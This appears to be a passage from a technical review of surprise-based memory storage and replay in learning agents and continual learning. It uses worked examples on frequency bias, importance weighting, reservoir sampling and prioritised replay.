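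This test was small, and its conditions were favourable because every point came from one of the clusters and there were no outliers to store by mistake. The learner also kept its summary, which represented the ordinary points, so the store only had to hold the exceptions.

### Compressing experience with a model that may be wrong

In *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory*, Nagy, Orbán and Wu (2025) turn this argument into a theory of human memory using rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of how much accuracy a record must lose as it gets smaller. A good model of the world saves space because the record can leave out whatever the model can fill in. Surprising details take the most space, and if the model is correct, they are noise, so an efficient system should drop them first.

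Nagy and colleagues object that if the model is wrong, the system drops the details it would need to correct it. Their example is someone learning to use a stovetop coffee pot. After many good cups, one tastes terrible because the water went in cold. The learner had judged water temperature irrelevant and kept no record of it, so they don't know what went wrong. Tracking every possible explanation in advance is impractical because four variables allow 543 causal structures, and five allow about 29,000.

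They propose that the brain keeps a trace of most experiences, faint for well-predicted ones and detailed for surprising ones, much like the scheme for storing the kettles' locations. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether varying the detail this way would protect a learner from getting stuck with the wrong model. They also cite people's accurate memory for surprising events as support, but the experiments on this conflict.

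A detailed record of the bad cup isn't enough to find the cause, either. If it shows cold water, rain and a new bag of beans, the learner still needs to know which of these were absent when the coffee was good. The faint traces of good cups don't include the water temperature. Unless the learner kept full records of a few ordinary cups, it must wait for another informative cup, such as a good one made with preheated water. So even a learner that stores episodes to find flaws in its model benefits from storing some unsurprising ones.

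The theory also differs from complementary learning systems on which order of experiences best supports learning. Nagy and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks learned two tasks better when the tasks alternated, whereas people did better when each task came in a block. They suggest that a block lets people find a simple structure and use it to compress later experiences. If so, replay would mainly help people with mixed experiences and networks with blocked ones. However, other experiments have found that people also benefit from mixing, especially when they have to tell similar things apart.

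### How a store of surprises misstates frequencies

The opposing view starts from a simple problem with proportions. Suppose a company's delivery vans make 10,000 trips and meet sheep on 1% of them. A gate stores 90% of the trips with sheep and 2% of the ordinary ones:

| | Trips | Stored | Share of the store | Weight of each stored trip | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sheep | 100 | 90 | 31% | 1.11 | 100 |
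| Ordinary | 9,900 | 198 | 69% | 50 | 9,900 |

A model trained on this store will predict sheep on 31% of trips and may send the vans on pointless detours. The subjective-timescale model's tendency to predict spheres in empty scenes is a milder form of the same error. The inflated prediction also lowers the surprisal of sheep from 6.6 bits to 1.7, so the gate may stop storing encounters with them.

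The agent can correct the proportions by weighting each stored trip by the inverse of its chance of storage, $\pi_i$. If $x_i$ is 1 for a trip with sheep and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i} = \frac{90/0.9}{90/0.9 + 198/0.02} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\%.$$

Weighting the trips raises the variance, because a few heavily weighted trips dominate the average. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is about 202. For an average over all trips, such as average fuel use, the 288 stored trips are therefore about as informative as 202 random ones, and the variance is 43% higher than with 288 random ones.

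With the weighted store, the agent knows less about ordinary trips but far more about sheep than it would with a random store, since a random store of 288 trips would contain only about three with sheep. The weighted store even gives a better estimate of how common sheep are, with a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the random store.

Much lower chances of storage cause bigger problems. If the gate stores one kind of trip only 0.1% of the time, each stored example gets a weight of 1,000, and after 1,000 such trips there is a 37% chance that the store contains none of them. A gate with a strict threshold never stores events below it, so there are no examples of those events to weight. The correction works only if the gate stores a random share of ordinary events and records the chance each one had of being stored. The agent must also adjust that chance whenever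 it deletes episodes to make room.

Keeping a summary is a remedy that takes fewer resources. Two counters, one for all trips and one for trips with sheep, give the correct rate no matter how distorted the store is. But counters work only for quantities the designer thought to count, and the coffee drinker had not thought to count cold water.

### Early comparisons of storage rules

Continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks, offers direct comparisons between storage rules. The network has to replay old experiences to avoid catastrophic forgetting, and it usually can't keep them all. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, trained a simulated car to cross five kinds of road junction, one after another, with 10,000 training experiences for each. The car had a small buffer of recent experiences and a long-term store, which they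 filled by one of four rules:

- Surprise keeps the experiences with the largest unsigned temporal-difference errors.
- Reward keeps those that led to the largest total rewards or penalties.
- Distribution matching keeps a random sample of everything so far.
- Coverage keeps experiences that have few similar ones in the store.

The random sample uses a method called reservoir sampling. Each experience gets a random number when it arrives, and a store of size $B$ keeps the $B$ experiences with the highest numbers. After $t$ experiences, each has the same chance, $B/t$, of being in the store, regardless of when it arrived. A store of 1,000 would end up with about 200 experiences from each of the five junctions.

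The car forgot earlier junctions when experiences were stored by surprise or reward, but not when they were stored by distribution matching or coverage. Distribution matching worked slightly better than coverage. Isele and Cosgun's explanation is that large errors mark what the network has not learned, whereas preventing forgetting requires examples of what it has learned. Keeping the experiences with the smallest errors did not work well either. Because the surprise rule kept only the largest errors, most experiences had no chance of being stored, and weighting the stored ones could not have made up for those missing.

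Random storage did worse when training time was unequal. The car practised right turns for 2,000 steps and then a six-lane crossing for 25,000. A random store of 1,000 experiences would contain only about 74 from right turns. Selecting for coverage kept more of them, and the car remembered right turns better.

Storing examples by surprise also did fairly well in another test, learning handwritten digits two at a time. That may be because a digit has a fixed correct label, while a temporal-difference error depends on the network's changing estimates of future reward. So this comparison counts against storing experiences with large temporal-difference errors more than against using surprise in general.

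### Noise, outliers and learnability

A store of surprises can also fill with noise. If 5% of a robot's camera frames are corrupted, and its gate stores 90% of those and 2% of the rest, corrupted frames will make up 70% of the store. If the robot stored frames at random, they would make up 5%.

Exploration researchers call a related difficulty the "noisy TV" problem. An agent that receives a bonus reward for visiting places it predicts badly may sit watching television static, because static never becomes predictable. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a maze where the agent could watch static at any time instead of searching for a red box. Basing the bonus on whether the prediction error itself was unfamiliar made a standard exploration method about 25% better at finding the box, but static still earned a larger bonus than anything else. The experiment concerned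 where an agent goes rather than what it stores. An agent that both seeks and stores surprises would be drawn to the static and would then store it as well.

Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, addressed noise in storage by adding a second criterion, learnability. Their surprise score is the surprisal of a new example given the examples already in memory. Learnability measures how well the memory would predict the same example after including it. The combined score is

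$$\text{score} = \underbrace{-\log p(y\,|\,\text{memory})}_{\text{surprise}} + \eta\,\underbrace{\log p(y\,|\,\text{memory and the new example})}_{\text{learnability}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the importance of learnability. With $\eta = 1$, the score is simply how far the example's surprisal falls once the memory contains it.

For example, an agent takes one thermometer reading in a familiar room and one in an unfamiliar room. It expects 20 degrees in both, and the thermometer's own error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The agent's forecast has a standard deviation of 1.05 degrees in the familiar room and 5 degrees in the unfamiliar room, where it is much less sure of the temperature.

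| Room | Reading | Surprisal before (nats) | Surprisal after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 35.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Familiar | 23.65 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

A gate on surprisal would treat the two readings alike. The combined score is high for the reading from the unfamiliar room, where the agent had much to learn, and low for the one from the familiar room, which looks like a faulty measurement. Static scores near zero once the agent knows its statistics, as it does with Bayesian surprise. But if the familiar room has really changed, perhaps because somebody turned up the heating, the rule will discount the first signs of the change.

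Sun and colleagues also found that a greedy gate replaces old examples too quickly when a new task starts, because almost everything is surprising at that point. The network still needs the old examples, but it doesn't yet need stored examples of the new task because it is already training on that task. Their final method therefore applies reservoir sampling to the examples that score above a moving threshold, which spreads the replacements over time.

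In image-recognition tests with balanced tasks, this method and plain reservoir sampling did best. When one task appeared up to 30 times as often as the others, the new method did better than reservoir sampling, because further examples of the common task stopped being informative. However, the tests gave every task equal weight in the score. Weighting tasks by how often they occurred would have reduced the disadvantage of a store that reflected those frequencies.

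### Surprise within each task

Random storage is still a widely used baseline, according to *SLE-FNO* (2026), but a recent study of language models reports that choosing examples by surprise can work better. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a series of up to 15 text tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Before each task, they computed the average surprisal per token of every training example and stored the examples with the highest values. They call this measure Bayesian surprise, but the formula is surprisal. The store held 2% of all the data, or about 20 examples per task by the end of the longest series.

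Selecting by surprise outperformed random replay and gave the best results to date on the long series. The researchers then added a second, slowly changing copy of the trainable weights, kept as a running average of the first. The combination improved on earlier methods by up to 5 percentage points. These results contrast with those of Isele and Cosgun, and with a 2022 comparison in language models by Araujo and colleagues, which Hazard and colleagues cite as another failure of selection by surprise.

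The design may explain much of the difference. The system was given the start of each task and reserved an equal share of the store for every task, so one task's surprising examples could not crowd out another's. Surprise affected only which examples were kept from each task. The data were also curated text collections, which probably contain less noise than a robot's camera feed.

Hazard and colleagues offer an incomplete theoretical explanation for the benefit. They show that the upper limit on forgetting grows with the mismatch between the store and past experience, which seems to favour a random store. They argue that storing surprising examples is a form of importance sampling, because these examples have the largest effect on the network's weights. But importance sampling also requires weighting each example by the inverse of its sampling probability, and their procedure trains on the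 stored examples with the ordinary, unweighted loss. The results show that the rule works on these tasks, but do not establish that the store represents the past accurately.

### Keeping everything and choosing what to replay

An agent with enough space can avoid the storage decision and apply surprise later, when it chooses what to replay. The standard method is prioritised experience replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015 for agents that learn video games. The agent keeps a large store of recent experiences and draws each one with a probability that depends on its unsigned temporal-difference error:

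$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the priority, $N$ is the number of stored experiences, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly priority matters. The weight $w_i$ corrects the bias by scaling the change to the network. The correction is complete when $\beta$ is 1, and Schaul and colleagues raise $\beta$ to 1 gradually during training.

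Suppose the delivery agent keeps all 10,000 trips but draws one with sheep 31% of the time. With full correction, each draw of a sheep trip gets a weight of 0.032 and each draw of an ordinary trip gets 1.44, so the agent studies sheep trips often but makes only a small update each time. The sheep trips then account for 1% of the total weight, which matches their share of the stored trips.

Errors of judgement are also easier to undo with prioritised replay than with a write gate. The agent updates an experience's priority each time it replays it, so it gradually stops replaying a trip that has become predictable. With a write gate, the agent decides only once whether to store an experience, using whatever model it has at the time, and can't recover what it discarded. As Nagy and colleagues point out, research on prioritised replay mostly concerns how often to replay an episode, not whether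 to keep it, although an episode with almost no chance of being replayed is nearly the same as one that was discarded.

### A surprise gate combined with replay

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) combines a surprise gate with periodic replay. The system learns to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in 50 successive tasks of 20 kinds each. A fixed, pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a small second network tries to reconstruct the full list from a partly hidden version. The reconstruction error is the surprise score. If the score passes a threshold, the system stores the list. In periodic "sleep" phases, it trains a simple classifier on the stored lists.

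Mouchon measured how well the system still recognised objects from the five oldest tasks, using two different pretrained networks, DINOv2 and I-JEPA:

| Training of the classifier | DINOv2 (%) | I-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 65.8 | 25.9 |
| Replay of the last five tasks only | 41.2 | 0.0 |
| Replay of everything | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Replay of surprising examples only | 84.2 | – |
| Replay of three examples per class | 78.8 | – |
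| All classes learned together | 84.4 | 78.5 |

Replaying only recent tasks was worse than no replay. Mouchon attributes this to extra practice on recent material pushing out the old. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, but the large differences are still informative.

The surprise gate matched full replay with half as many stored examples. That saves space, but doesn't show that selecting by surprise works better than selecting at random, because Mouchon did not test a random half. Three examples per class already gave 78.8%, so the full store must have been very repetitive, and a random half might have done just as well.

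*Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* applies the same design to working out who is speaking in a recording, and the results followed the same order. On three meetings, the error rate was 18.1% when the system reviewed its whole record every minute, 20.8% with no review, and 23.5% when it reviewed only the last two minutes. On five broadcast recordings, the corresponding rates were 8.0%, 11.1% and 18.4%.

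The cause must be different, though, because this system doesn't train anything during use. Its "replay" sorts the stored voice samples into speakers again, and with only two minutes of samples it lacks the early evidence that links the groups. The advantage also applies only to the final transcript. Each review could renumber the speakers, which raised the error rate of the live labels on the meetings from 20.8% without review to 58.2%.

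In another test from this project, the system repeated surprising samples more often during the review, which misstated how frequently they had occurred. It then split single speakers into several, because the sorting method treated the copies as independent evidence. Prioritised replay uses weights to correct for this kind of repetition, but the sorting method had no such correction.

### When each storage rule should work best

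How the agent uses its store probably matters most. An agent that looks up one episode at a time needs the relevant episode to be there, but it doesn't matter if the store exaggerates how common such episodes are. The campus robot used its clips this way, and surprising clips served it better than random ones. An agent that trains on its store needs it to contain events in the right proportions, unless the agent can correct them with weights or a separate summary.

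Selecting memories by surprise helps most when the store is small. A random store of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing none with sheep, so an agent that needs to recall one would often fail. A random store of 2,000 trips contains about 20, which may be enough, and selection then adds less. An agent with room for every trip does better to keep them all and prioritise at replay.

When observations are noisy, storing events at random works better than selecting them by surprisal or raw prediction error. Selecting them by Bayesian surprise, or using a learnability criterion, avoids most of the harm from noise, provided that the agent's model can represent the noise as noise. Otherwise the agent will keep storing noise as if it were learnable.

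In a changing environment, the better storage rule depends on whether the old conditions return. If a new road layout permanently replaces the old one after 10,000 trips, only 9% of a random store will show the new layout 1,000 trips later. A surprise gate will have stored many more of the new trips, because the old model predicted them badly, so the agent can adapt sooner. But if the old layout returns each winter, a greedy gate may already have deleted the trips that show it. Random storage protects those trips better, and equal quotas for each layout protect them better still if the agent can tell when the layout changes.

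An agent that needs both recall and training can divide its store. *H2C* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other road users, keeps two buffers, one filled by reservoir sampling and the other with examples chosen to differ from one another. The delivery agent could store 500 random trips and 500 surprising ones. The random half would contain about five trips with sheep, enough to show that such trips are rare, and the surprising half could hold all 100. The agent would search both halves when it needs a precedent, but estimate how often things happen from the random half alone.
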